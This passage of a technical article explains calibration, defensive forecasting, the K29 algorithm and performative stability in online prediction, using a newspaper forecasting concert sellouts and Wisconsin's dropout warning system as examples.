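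In 2025 Binghui Peng found a method that needs about d^(1/ε²) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) recovers this result with a simpler proof, using a method that draws its forecasts from averages of past outcomes. For a fixed ε the number of rounds is now only a power of d, but that power is 100 when ε = 0.1 and the constant in the exponent is 1. For ten outcomes the older grid would then need 10^10 rounds and the new method 10^100, so the new method is better only when there are many outcomes.

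The same paper proves that when d is large enough compared with 1/ε, any method needs a number of rounds that is exponential in a power of 1/ε. In the worst case, calibrating a full list of probabilities for many outcomes to high accuracy therefore takes impractically many rounds, even with sealed forecasts.

### What users gain from calibration

Suppose the owner of a bar near the town hall uses the forecasts to decide whether to hire an extra bartender. The bartender costs $30 and brings in $100 if the concert sells out, so the owner hires when the forecast is above 0.3.

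In the 40-week table, the owner hires nobody in the ten weeks when the forecast is 0.2. Concerts in those weeks sold out 40% of the time, so hiring every time would have earned 4 × $100 − 10 × $30 = $100. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 led to the right decision. The owner's swap regret, the gain from the best rule that replaces each action with another, is therefore $100.

A gap between forecast and frequency hurts the owner only if 0.3 lies between them, and then it costs at most $100 times the gap each week. The swap regret is therefore at most $100 times the absolute calibration error, or $300 here. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly prove that any user with payoffs between −1 and 1 has external regret of at most four times the absolute calibration error. Their argument also works for swap regret. In *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, Roth and Shi (2024) credit a 1997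 paper by Foster and Vohra with the general result that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no swap regret.

This is a strong guarantee because the newspaper does not need to know who its readers are or what they care about. It is even stronger for users who adjust gradually, such as a bar owner deciding how much beer to order. A small gap makes the order slightly wrong, and the loss grows only with the square of the gap. Luo and colleagues show that swap regret in such problems is at most a constant times the squared calibration error, so it grows at the slower T^(1/3) rate.

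Full calibration is more than most users need. The bar owner only needs forecasts above 0.3 to be right on average, and those below 0.3 to be right on average too, rather than forecasts of 0.71 and 0.72 each to be correct. For any user of a yes-or-no forecast, each action corresponds to an interval of forecast values. Roth and Shi therefore ask only that the forecasts be right on average within every interval. On a grid with spacing 1/√T there are at most about T intervals, few enough for an algorithm to handle all at once. Every user then has swap regret of about √T, up to a logarithmic factor and the number of actions. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu later removed the dependence on the number of actions.

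### U-calibration

A weaker goal is to protect users only from external regret, so that no user would have done better by ignoring the forecasts and taking the same action every week. A good Brier score does not guarantee even this.

In the earlier example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the newspaper prints 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. Suppose a reader can bet on each concert. A bet on a sellout wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against one wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Over 10,000 weeks, a reader who follows the newspaper's forecasts wins 3,000, while one who always bets on a sellout wins 4,000. The newspaper had lower Brier loss than any fixed forecast, but its forecasts of 0 were wrong 20% of the time. At these odds, a 20% chance of a sellout is well worth betting on.

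*U-calibration error* is the largest external regret of the forecasts under any proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1. Each user's decision problem amounts to such a rule, so low U-calibration error guarantees every user low external regret. Checking only threshold decisions like the bar owner's is enough to determine the error to within a factor of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps U-calibration error to order √T. According to Luo and colleagues, the best possible rate for K outcomes is √(KT), so adding outcomes raises U-calibration error far less than it raises full calibration error.

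However, users who take a U-calibrated forecast at face value can still make avoidable mistakes. Suppose concerts alternate between selling out and not selling out, and the newspaper prints 0.6 before each sellout and 0.4 before every other concert. Every forecast is on the correct side of 1/2, so no user would do better by relying on the average rate of 1/2. But the bar owner, whose threshold is 0.3, hires a bartender every week and wastes $30 on each concert that doesn't sell out. The owner could avoid this loss by switching from "hire" to "don't hire" whenever the forecast is 0.4. If the newspaper had printed the calibrated forecast of 0 in those weeks, the owner would have known not to hire.

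### Calibrated but uninformative

On the same alternating concerts, a newspaper that prints 1/2 every week is perfectly calibrated over any even number of weeks. A newspaper that prints 1 before every sellout and 0 before every flop is also perfectly calibrated. Both have zero swap regret, but the first gives its readers only the long-run average, so a certain sellout and a certain flop get the same forecast.

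This matters for prediction error. Let q_t be the actual probability in week t, and let q̄_p be the average of these probabilities over the weeks with forecast p. Then

Σ (p_t − q_t)² = Σ n_p (p − q̄_p)² + Σ (q_t − q̄_{p_t})².

Apart from luck in the outcomes, the first part is the squared calibration error, which swap regret controls. The second part measures how much the actual probability varies among concerts with the same forecast. It is zero for the newspaper that prints 1 and 0 correctly, and T/4 for the one that always prints 1/2. Swap regret leaves out only this second part, while external regret leaves out all variation in the actual probabilities.

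A newspaper can correct a badly calibrated source's forecasts and keep them informative. If a source gives only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, as in the example above, printing 0.2 and 0.8 instead makes the forecasts calibrated and reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.16 a week. This requires knowing the 80% in advance. In *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg instead correct a source's forecasts as the outcomes arrive, which achieves calibration without adding much to the source's original loss.

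## Calibration when the outcome reacts to the published forecast

In the previous section, the newspaper drew its forecast at random and kept it sealed until the concert was over. If it instead publishes the forecast before the concert and readers react to it, no method can guarantee calibration at every exact forecast value. The newspaper can still guarantee that its forecasts are right on average across neighbouring values, even if the response function jumps.

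### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each week to choose between forecasting a 0.49 and a 0.51 chance that the concert sells out, and the town fills the hall in half of the weeks. If the town has to decide before it sees the forecast, its decision can't depend on the coin. About half of the concerts with each forecast then sell out, so both forecasts are nearly right. If the newspaper prints the forecast first, the town can fill the hall after every 0.49 and stay at home after every 0.51, which makes the sellout rates 1 and 0.

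Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, point out that randomised calibration requires the forecast to stay hidden until the outcome is determined, which is awkward for a weather forecaster who has to announce it beforehand. In practice the announcement does no harm because it doesn't affect whether it rains, but concert-goers do react to a published forecast. Under the self-defeating response, the squared calibration error is at least T/4 however the newspaper randomises, as it was for deterministic methods.

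### The impossibility arguments of 1985

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. This probability comes from the forecaster's own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee calibration if the prior is wrong. Dawid doubted that any prior would be calibrated whatever happened, but he didn't rule it out.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, a one-page note by Oakes (1985), showed that calibration can be impossible when the outcome depends on the published forecast. For example, suppose the probability of rain is x + 1/2 when the forecast x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is higher. It then rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.3 and 30% of the time after a forecast of 0.7. No forecast equals the probability it induces, so any value the forecaster uses repeatedly will differ from the frequency of rain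 on the days it is used.

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes an even simpler construction that Dawid gave in reply. The event happens if the forecast is below 1/2 and does not happen otherwise. This differs from the self-defeating response only when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

Dawid's example is much more damaging than Oakes's. In Oakes's example, a forecast of 0.501 induces a probability of 0.499. A forecaster who always gives 0.501 is not calibrated, but the error is only 0.002, which is too small to matter in practice. In Dawid's example, every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2.

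Both arguments concern deterministic forecasters, but they also apply to a newspaper that randomises its forecast and then publishes it, because an opponent who can read the published number doesn't need to predict it.

### Exact calibration would require accurate forecasts

A calibrated forecaster can be uninformative when concerts with the same forecast have different probabilities of selling out. If the response function f is fixed, this cannot happen, because every concert with forecast p has the same probability of selling out once the forecast is published, f(p). The squared calibration error then equals the total squared prediction error plus the effect of chance.

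Swap regret gives a precise version of one direction. One of the rules in the swap benchmark replaces each forecast p by f(p). The best rule does at least as well, so regret against the induced probability is at most swap regret, which equals the squared calibration error. Combining this with the earlier bound for a single record, we get, with probability at least 99%,

total squared prediction error ≤ 2 × squared calibration error + 18.4.

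For example, if the squared calibration error after 10,000 weeks is 100, the average prediction error is at most 0.148.

Accurate forecasts reliably give a small calibration error only if the newspaper reuses its forecast values. If every forecast is accurate, luck typically adds at most about 1/4 to the squared calibration error for each value used, or about 25 for the 101 multiples of 0.01. But if the newspaper never prints the same number twice, the calibration error can be large even though every forecast is accurate.

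Calibration at exact values is therefore at least as hard as accurate prediction. It is impossible when every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2, as happens under the self-defeating response.

### Tests that vary continuously

We can describe calibration as a collection of tests. A test c gives each forecast p a weight c(p), and the newspaper passes if the total

Σ c(p_t)(y_t − p_t)

is small compared with T. To check calibration at exactly 0.5, we give 0.5 a weight of 1 and every other forecast a weight of 0. To check a band of forecasts, we give weight 1 to everything inside the band.

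The weights in both tests jump, and the self-defeating town exploits this by changing its behaviour at the same point. Kakade and Foster therefore allow only tests whose weights change gradually (*Lipschitz continuous* tests, where a change in the forecast changes the weight by at most a fixed multiple of that change). They call forecasts *weakly calibrated* if the average for every such test tends to zero, and prove that a deterministic method can achieve this for every sequence of outcomes. Because the method is deterministic, anyone who knows it and the past outcomes can calculate the next forecast, so publishing that forecast reveals nothing new.

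Vovk and colleagues use continuous tests they call "fuzzy points". Each gives full weight to one forecast value, and the weight falls gradually to zero over nearby values. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the idea goes back essentially to Leonid Levin, and Kakade and Foster later rediscovered it, as did Takemura.

The running mean's record under the self-defeating response, which alternates between 1/2 and slightly higher forecasts, shows the difference. After 10,000 weeks the record includes:

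| Forecasts | Weeks | Average forecast | Share sold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 4,999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Above 0.5 and up to 0.51 | 4,975 | 0.5003 | 0 |
| From 0.49 to 0.51 | 9,974 | 0.5001 | 0.501 |

The first two rows are as badly calibrated as forecasts near 1/2 can be, while the third is almost perfectly calibrated. The miscalibration is visible only when forecasts of 0.5 are separated from forecasts like 0.5001. Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who can measure forecasts only with finite precision cannot detect it.

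The running mean does not always pass continuous tests. Suppose the first 5,000 concerts sell out and the next 5,000 do not. The forecast then falls slowly from 1 towards 1/2. It lies between 0.5 and 0.6 for 1,666 weeks in which no concert sells out. A newspaper that wants a guarantee for every sequence needs another method.

When f is continuous, passing every continuous test is enough for accurate forecasts, because c(p) = f(p) − p is itself a continuous test. In a week with forecast p, the expected value of (f(p) − p)(y − p) is (f(p) − p)², the squared prediction error. The average squared error of a newspaper that passes this test therefore tends to zero. The newspaper does not need to know f, because a method that passes all continuous tests also passes this one. If f is discontinuous, so is f(p) − p, and the argument fails.

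The same reasoning works for several outcomes, so weak calibration can find fixed points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes that this holds for arbitrary continuous functions, and that the closely related smooth calibration can do the same. Kakade and Foster use this to study games in which all players respond to a public forecast of everyone's actions. Over time, most forecasts come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

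Such a powerful method is unlikely to be fast. Hazan and Kakade show in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that an efficient algorithm with a low weak calibration rate would give an efficient way to find approximate Nash equilibria, and so to solve every problem in PPAD. This obstacle doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no event, because a simple search is enough.

### Betting against the newspaper

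Vovk and colleagues derive their method from a betting game. A sceptical reader can bet on each concert at the newspaper's odds. With a stake of S, the reader wins S(1 − p) if the concert sells out and loses Sp if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against a sellout. If the printed numbers are the true probabilities, a reader who starts with $1 and never risks going into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. A reader who reaches $100 has therefore found strong evidence against the forecasts.

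Now suppose the reader has to announce the stake S(p) for every possible forecast p before the newspaper prints one. If S is continuous, the newspaper can always prevent the reader from making money:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, it prints that p, and the reader has nothing at stake.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, it prints 1. The reader is then betting on a sellout at odds that can't produce a profit.
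- If S(p) is negative for every p, it prints 0, for the same reason.

This works whichever outcome occurs, so it does not matter whether the town sees the forecast first. It fails if the stake can change abruptly as the forecast changes. A reader who bets on a sellout when the forecast is at most 1/2, and against one when it is higher, always has money at stake and wins at least half the stake every week in the self-defeating town.

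*Defensive forecasting* means choosing forecasts so that a particular betting strategy cannot win. The choice of strategy matters a great deal. The simplest one uses a single test that gives every forecast a weight of 1, so the reader bets on a sellout whenever sellouts have so far exceeded the sum of the forecasts. Perdomo and Recht show that the forecaster defends against this strategy by starting with a forecast of 0 and then printing the previous week's outcome every week. The sum of the forecasts then stays within 1 of the number of sellouts, but in the self-defeating town every forecast is completely wrong.

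The newspaper's forecasts even do better on this test than the true probabilities. If a fair coin decides whether each concert sells out, the true forecast of 0.5 typically misses the number of sellouts by about 40 after 10,000 weeks. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk finds the same pattern for more demanding tests. He calls it a puzzle that defensive forecasts can be better calibrated than the true probabilities, which are surely more useful.

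### The K29 algorithm

A more useful version keeps a running total for each of k continuous tests. Before week t, let E_j be the total of c_j(p_i)(y_i − p_i) over earlier weeks. A positive E_j means that the forecasts to which test j gives weight have been too low. The newspaper combines the totals into a *correction function*,

S_t(p) = c_1(p)E_1 + c_2(p)E_2 + … + c_k(p)E_k.

If forecasts similar to p have been too low, S_t(p) tends to be positive. The newspaper then chooses its forecast as follows:

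1. If S_t(1) is at least 0, it prints 1.
2. Otherwise, if S_t(0) is at most 0, it prints 0.
3. Otherwise S_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between. The newspaper finds such a point by repeated halving and prints it.

This is the K29 algorithm, named after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. Vovk and colleagues first derived it informally from a betting strategy, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* later derived it directly from the weak law.

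We can try it in the self-defeating town with three tests. The *low* test has weight 1 − 2p below 1/2 and 0 above it. The *high* test has weight 2p − 1 above 1/2 and 0 below it. The *middle* test has the remaining weight, so the three weights add up to 1.

| Week | Low total | Middle total | High total | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
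| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | −1.22 | 0.522 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.44 | −1.24 | 0.346 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.504 | 0 |

Each row shows the totals before the newspaper prints its forecast. In week 3, for example, the correction function is 1 − 2p, which is zero at 0.5. The concert sells out, so the forecast of 0.5 was too low. This raises the middle total to 0.5 and the next forecast to 0.667.

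The guarantee follows by induction on V, the sum of the squared totals. In week t each total changes by c_j(p_t)(y_t − p_t), so V changes by

2(y_t − p_t)S_t(p_t) + (y_t − p_t)² Σ c_j(p_t)².

The first term is never positive. If the newspaper printed 1, then y_t − p_t cannot be positive and S_t(p_t) is not negative. If it printed 0, the signs are the other way round. In the third case S_t(p_t) is zero. The second term is at most k, because no weight exceeds 1 in size. V therefore grows by at most k a week and is at most kT after T weeks. Since no single squared total can exceed V, every test satisfies

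|Σ c_j(p_t)(y_t − p_t)| ≤ √(kT).

For ten tests over 10,000 weeks, the limit is 316, or 0.032 a week. The proof covers both possible outcomes after the forecast is fixed, so the limit holds however readers react.

In the three-test example the squared weights add up to at most 1, so the limit is √T, or 100 after 10,000 weeks. This limit keeps the forecasts close to 1/2 on average. Each forecast below 1/2 leads to a sellout and adds at least 1/2 − p to the low total. Each forecast above 1/2 adds at least p − 1/2 to the size of the high total. The forecasts' distances from 1/2 therefore sum to at most 200 over 10,000 weeks, an average of 0.02, although every forecast is still wrong by at least 1/2.

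### One method for all continuous tests

The newspaper does not have to choose a short list of tests. We can also write the correction function as

S_t(p) = Σ K(p, p_i)(y_i − p_i),

where the sum runs over earlier weeks. K(p, p_i), called a *kernel*, measures the similarity of two forecasts. For a list of tests it is the sum of the products c_j(p)c_j(p_i), but other kernels correspond to infinitely many tests at once.

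Vovk and colleagues tested K29 with a bell-shaped kernel, which gives weight only to errors on very similar forecasts. On 1,000 fair coin flips, K29's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a rule close to the running mean. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when 1,000 zeros followed, then rose again during 1,000 ones but lingered around 0.5 on the way.

Vovk's variant, K29*, adds a small pull towards 1/2. With a suitable kernel, it satisfies a bound for every test that has a finite average squared slope:

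|Σ c(p_t)(y_t − p_t)| ≤ √((A² + D)T/3),

where A is the average of c(p) over all p from 0 to 1 and D is the average of its squared slope. Steep tests therefore have weak guarantees. Take a band from 0.45 to 0.55 whose weight rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.08 at one edge and falls in the same way at the other. After 10,000 weeks the bound is 289. If the edges are four times as steep, it is 577. For a band with perfectly sharp edges, the bound is infinite.

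Applying the bound to the test f(p) − p shows how the guarantee on prediction error weakens as f gets steeper. In the crowd-hating town, where f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p between the cut-offs, the expected total squared error over 10,000 weeks is at most 122, so the average error is at most 0.11. For the response that falls from 1 to 0 between 0.4995 and 0.5005, the limit on the average error is 0.43, which is nearly useless. If f has a jump, there is no limit. These are worst-case figures, and the running mean did far better in both towns.

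### Multicalibration

Forecasts can be calibrated overall but too high for famous bands and too low for local ones. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups at once. A test now has the form c(x, p), where x describes the concert, so one test might apply only to famous bands with forecasts near 0.7. K29 needs no change, because the newspaper knows x before it chooses p, and the correction function only has to be continuous in p.

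The right tests can also guarantee low external regret. Suppose a competitor forecasts h_t in week t. Under the Brier score, a line of algebra shows that the newspaper's regret against the competitor is at most

2 Σ h_t(y_t − p_t) − 2 Σ p_t(y_t − p_t).

A newspaper that passes two tests, one weighted by the competitor's forecast and the other by its own, therefore has low regret against that competitor. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses tests of this kind to compete with combinations of many simple predictors. Noarov and Roth avoid full calibration because no online method can achieve it at the rates they want. Their method had the lowest Brier loss on two of four real data streams and came close to the best on the other two. Across all their experiments, the competing ensembles, which each maintained 100 predictors, took 20 to 66 times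 as long per forecast as their method did.

### Perdomo's conversion theorem

K29's guarantee covers the forecasts it has already made. If a newspaper wants to stop learning and use a fixed predictor for future concerts, it can build one from any online multicalibration algorithm. Perdomo proved this in 2025 without assuming that the response is smooth.

The newspaper first runs the algorithm for n concerts, publishing every forecast. In each round, the algorithm has a rule that turns a concert's description x into a forecast, and the newspaper saves all n rules. For each later concert, it picks one saved rule at random, with equal probabilities, and publishes that rule's forecast. If concerts have no descriptions, the saved rules are the n past forecasts, and the newspaper publishes one of them at random.

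Suppose the algorithm guarantees, for every sequence of outcomes, that each of k tests with weights between −1 and 1 has a total of at most B(n) in absolute value. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the random predictor satisfies

|expected value of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ B(n)/n + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n)

for all k tests at once. The expected value here covers a new concert, the random choice of rule, and the outcome that the published forecast causes.

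The proof has three steps:

1. The random predictor's expected value on a test is the average of the n saved rules' expected values. This is true because the outcome depends only on the concert and the printed number. A rule therefore induces the same probabilities when the newspaper reuses it as it did in training.
2. In each training round, the observed value of c(x, p)(y − p) differs from the rule's expected value only by luck. The total luck is a martingale with steps of at most 2, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits it to √(8n ln(2/δ)) for a single test. Dividing δ among the k tests gives a limit that holds for all of them.
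3. The observed total is at most B(n), by the online guarantee.

The response function can have any number of jumps, because no step of the proof compares the outcomes of two different forecasts. Earlier results on retraining needed the response to change gradually so that successive models would converge, but here the rules need not converge. The tests still have to be continuous in p if the newspaper uses K29.

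For ten tests, K29 has B(n) = √(10n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is

√(10/10,000) + 4√((ln 10 + ln 20)/10,000) = 0.032 + 0.092 = 0.124.

Most of this bound is an allowance for chance. Perdomo rounds up the constant to simplify the formula, and by our calculation the unrounded version gives 0.101. Both bounds shrink by a factor of ten with 100 times as many concerts.

Even so, 0.124 is a weak guarantee for a narrow test. Suppose a test covers a band that contains half of all the forecasts. Ignoring the soft edges, the average gap between forecast and outcome in that band could be as large as 0.25. If the band contains only an eighth of the forecasts, the gap could be almost 1, so the bound rules out practically nothing.

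Randomness has a different purpose here than in the sealed-envelope case, because readers may see the number the newspaper draws and react to it. The draw matters because, when the response has jumps, there may be no single number that is right even on average. In the self-defeating town, a newspaper that always prints 0.5 sees every concert sell out. If it prints 0.5 half the time and 0.5001 the other half, half the concerts sell out. Printing the average of the saved forecasts would lose the guarantee, because the newspaper would again be printing a single number.

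The theorem also assumes that the forecasts do not affect which concerts take place, and that readers respond the same way after training as during it. If readers' habits change, the fixed predictor can become badly calibrated, but K29's guarantee still holds if the newspaper keeps running the algorithm.

### What a reader can infer from one number

Suppose the newspaper passes its tests and prints 0.5. A reader can infer that about half of the concerts with forecasts near 0.5 have sold out, if there have been enough of them. Tonight's concert may still have a probability of selling out that is far from 0.5. If the chance of a sellout varies continuously and not too steeply with the forecast, most printed numbers are close to the probabilities they produce, although any particular one may not be. If the chance jumps at some forecast, every printed number can be badly wrong.

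Whether this matters depends on the decision. The running mean's forecasts for the self-defeating town are almost all close to 1/2. If a bartender costs $30 and a sellout is worth $100, the bar owner from the previous section hires nearly every week and makes about $20 a week, as a forecast of 0.5 would suggest. If the bartender costs $50, the owner hires only when the forecast is above 1/2. That happens in the 5,000 even weeks, none of which has a sellout, so the owner loses $250,000.

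Kakade and Foster's solution is for each reader to round the published forecast privately and at random. If the newspaper prints 0.8606, a reader who wants two decimals uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. When the published forecasts are weakly calibrated, the rounded ones are calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to an error about as large as the rounding. This works because the outcome may depend on the printed number but not on a reader's private draw. An owner who rounds to multiples of 0.1 would use 0.5 in both odd and even weeks and would roughly break even.

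Passing the tests also does not show that the newspaper chose a good number to print. Perdomo gives an example in which almost perfectly calibrated forecasts have nearly the worst possible expected score.

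## What no-regret learning guarantees for a mixture of models

Perdomo's conversion theorem applies to calibrated algorithms and assumes that forecasts do not affect which concerts take place. Farina and Perdomo drop both conditions. Suppose a forecaster runs any deterministic algorithm with sublinear external regret, keeps all T models that it produces, and picks one at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo show that no single model would then beat this mixture by more than R(T)/T on the resulting data, however people respond to the forecasts. Even with this guarantee, every forecast in the mixture is badly wrong in the worst case.

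### Stable mixtures

A published model can change both the cases it has to predict and their outcomes. For example, when a bank adopts a new credit model, applicants may change what they report about themselves. A *performatively stable mixture* allows for both effects. The forecaster draws a model at random, people respond to the drawn model, and the forecaster records the model's loss on the resulting data. The mixture is stable to within ε if no fixed alternative would lower the expected loss on the same data by more than ε. We call the smallest such ε the *stability error*.

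Suppose the newspaper in the self-defeating town prints 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half. Half of the concerts sell out, so the best fixed alternative is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.25 a week. The mixture's average loss is 0.2505, so its stability error is 0.0005. No single forecast has a stability error nearly this small. If the newspaper always prints 0.5, every concert sells out. A forecast of 1 would have had no loss on those concerts, so the stability error is 0.25.

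An online algorithm builds a stable mixture as it learns. In each round, the forecaster deploys the current model, observes one data point and feeds it to the algorithm, which returns the next model. After T rounds, the mixture that weights the T deployed models equally has an expected stability error of at most R(T)/T. For the running mean over 10,000 weeks, this bound is about 0.001.

### The proof

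Choose any fixed alternative. Let d_t be the amount by which model t's loss exceeded the alternative's on the data point from round t, and let Δ_t be the expected value of that difference on data that model t gives rise to. The mixture's expected disadvantage is the average of the Δ_t, which we can split in two:

(1/T) Σ Δ_t = (1/T) Σ (Δ_t − d_t) + (1/T) Σ d_t.

The last sum is the algorithm's regret against the alternative on the actual data, so the last term is at most R(T)/T.

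The sum of Δ_t − d_t is luck. Because the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier data determine model t before the new data point arrives. That data point is a fresh draw from the distribution that model t induces, so Δ_t − d_t has an expected value of zero given the past. The total luck is therefore a martingale with expected value zero.

Like Perdomo's proof, this one never compares the data from two different models, so the response can have any number of jumps. The regret bound holds even if people choose the data after seeing the model, but both theorems assume that a model produces the same distribution of data after training as during it.

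The R(T)/T guarantee holds on average over possible training runs, against an alternative chosen in advance. An alternative chosen to suit a particular run could do better. Farina and Perdomo also prove a bound for a single run by applying a martingale inequality to a fine grid of alternatives. For the running mean after 10,000 weeks, we calculate a bound of 0.089 that holds with 95% probability, almost 90 times the bound in expectation. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether the faster rate, which holds in expectation, can also hold with high probability.

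### Rates for common algorithms

Dividing any regret bound by T now gives a bound on the stability error. In the table, G is the steepest slope of the loss, D is the width of the range of models, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, d is the number of parameters, and α measures how strongly exp-concave the loss is. For the newspaper's Brier score, G = 2, D = 1, γ = 2, d = 1 and α = 1/2.

| Algorithm | Type of loss | Bound on stability error | Newspaper, T = 10,000 |
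|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all past data | Strongly convex | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | 0.001 |
| Gradient descent, steps 1/(γt) | Strongly convex | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | 0.001 |
| Gradient descent, steps D/(G√t) | Convex | 3GD/(2√T) | 0.03 |
| Online Newton step | Exp-concave | 2(1/α + GD) d ln T/T | 0.007 |

Retraining on all past data is follow the leader, which for the newspaper means forecasting the running mean. Retraining on only the latest data does not guarantee sublinear regret. In the self-defeating town, this method's forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, and the mixture of them loses 1 a week. A fixed forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.25 a week, so the stability error is the difference, 0.75.

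The online Newton step is for models with several parameters. Suppose the newspaper's forecast is a weighted sum of facts about the concert, such as the ticket price and the day of the week. The squared loss on one concert depends only on the forecast, so changing the weights without changing the forecast leaves the loss the same. The loss is therefore not strongly convex, but it is exp-concave if the forecasts stay within a fixed range. The online Newton step takes smaller steps in directions where past losses were steep and larger ones elsewhere, which keeps regret logarithmic in T.

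Earlier results needed stronger assumptions. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues in 2020, and later Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao, proved that gradient descent converges to a stable model at a rate of 1/T if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the response is weak enough that ρ, the largest factor by which retraining can multiply the distance between two models, is below 1. The new theorem matches this rate up to a factor of ln T for any response. However, the older results are stronger where they apply, because they guarantee that the algorithm approaches one particular stable model, while the new theorem bounds only the average loss of a mixture.

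### Cut-offs in Wisconsin schools

Farina and Perdomo use the Wisconsin schools to argue that real responses can change abruptly with a small change in a prediction. Since 2012, the state has run a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to the estimate and labels the student high-risk if the result is below 0.785. The state recommends that schools help high-risk students first, so two students with almost identical scores can receive different treatment. If the help works, a low prediction makes a student more likely to graduate.

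Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* by comparing students just below the cut-off with students just above it. They estimated that the high-risk label raises the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Students' priority jumps at the cut-off by design, but the interval includes zero, so graduation rates may not jump there at all.

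Farina and Perdomo describe the jump as established, and in their formula the chance of graduating is far lower above the cut-off than below it. This could be true only of students right at the cut-off. Across all students the pattern is reversed, with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

Even if the jump is real, the unavoidable forecast error would be small. Suppose a group of similar students graduates with probability 0.761 without help and 0.809 with it, and schools help everyone with a forecast below 0.785. A forecast below the cut-off then raises the graduation probability to 0.809, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.761. No forecast matches the probability that results from it, but one near the cut-off is off by only about 0.024, half the size of the jump.

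Feedback also arrives slowly in the Wisconsin system. The state trains a new model for each grade every year, using only students old enough to have graduated, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 relied on students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. But the theorem assumes the data from one model arrive before the next model is deployed. Even without the delay, ten yearly models would be too few, because with the newspaper's constants, the faster bound in the table is still 0.33 at T = 10.

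### Stability from fewer models

Organisations often have plenty of data but can change their models only rarely. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for this case that needs about d ln(1/ε) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the no-regret approach needs a number that grows as a power of 1/ε.

The method keeps a region of candidate models and deploys one from near its middle. It estimates the average slope of the loss on the resulting data and discards the side of the region where the loss would be higher. Once the region is small enough, it calculates weights for the models it has already deployed.

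For a single forecast, this means repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. In the self-defeating town, the newspaper first prints 0.5. The concert sells out, so a higher forecast would have done better, and the newspaper discards everything below 0.5. It then prints 0.75, the concert does not sell out, and the newspaper discards everything above 0.75. The next two forecasts are 0.625 and 0.5625, and the tenth overall is about 0.501. Equal weights on the tenth forecast and the initial 0.5 give the mixture from the earlier example, with a stability error of 0.0005. The running mean still has a stability error of about 0.003 after 1,000 weeks.

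Ten weeks are enough only because each forecast completely determines the outcome. If outcomes were random, the newspaper would have to repeat each forecast many times to estimate the slope. For convex losses in general, the number of observations per deployment grows as 1/ε², so the method reduces the number of model changes but not necessarily the amount of data needed.

The same paper identifies two limits on stability. An exactly stable mixture may not exist, even when mixtures with arbitrarily small errors do. In the self-defeating town, for example, the newspaper can shrink the error by replacing 0.501 with 0.5001 or 0.50001, but the error never reaches zero.

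The loss also has to be convex. A counterexample is the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which decreases as the model θ gets farther from the data point z. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1, and each model induces data at z = θ. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data. For any mixture, either 0 or 1 has a mean squared distance of at least 1/4 from the data, so the stability error is at least 1/4.

### What stability says about error

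A stable mixture of fixed forecasts has to satisfy a simple inequality. Let p be the forecast drawn from the mixture, y the outcome it leads to, and ȳ the average outcome. Under the Brier score the best fixed alternative is ȳ, so a mixture that is stable to within ε satisfies

E(p − y)² ≤ E(y − ȳ)² + ε.

Now write p − y as (p − ȳ) − (y − ȳ) and expand the square:

E(p − y)² = E(p − ȳ)² − 2 Cov(p, y) + E(y − ȳ)².

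The term E(y − ȳ)² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

E(p − ȳ)² ≤ 2 Cov(p, y) + ε.

The forecasts' mean squared distance from the average outcome is thus at most twice the covariance of forecast and outcome, plus the stability error. Forecasts in a stable mixture can therefore be spread out only if this covariance is positive, meaning that higher forecasts tend to go with more sellouts.

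The inequality says where the forecasts lie but not whether they are right, as three mixtures with equal weights show:

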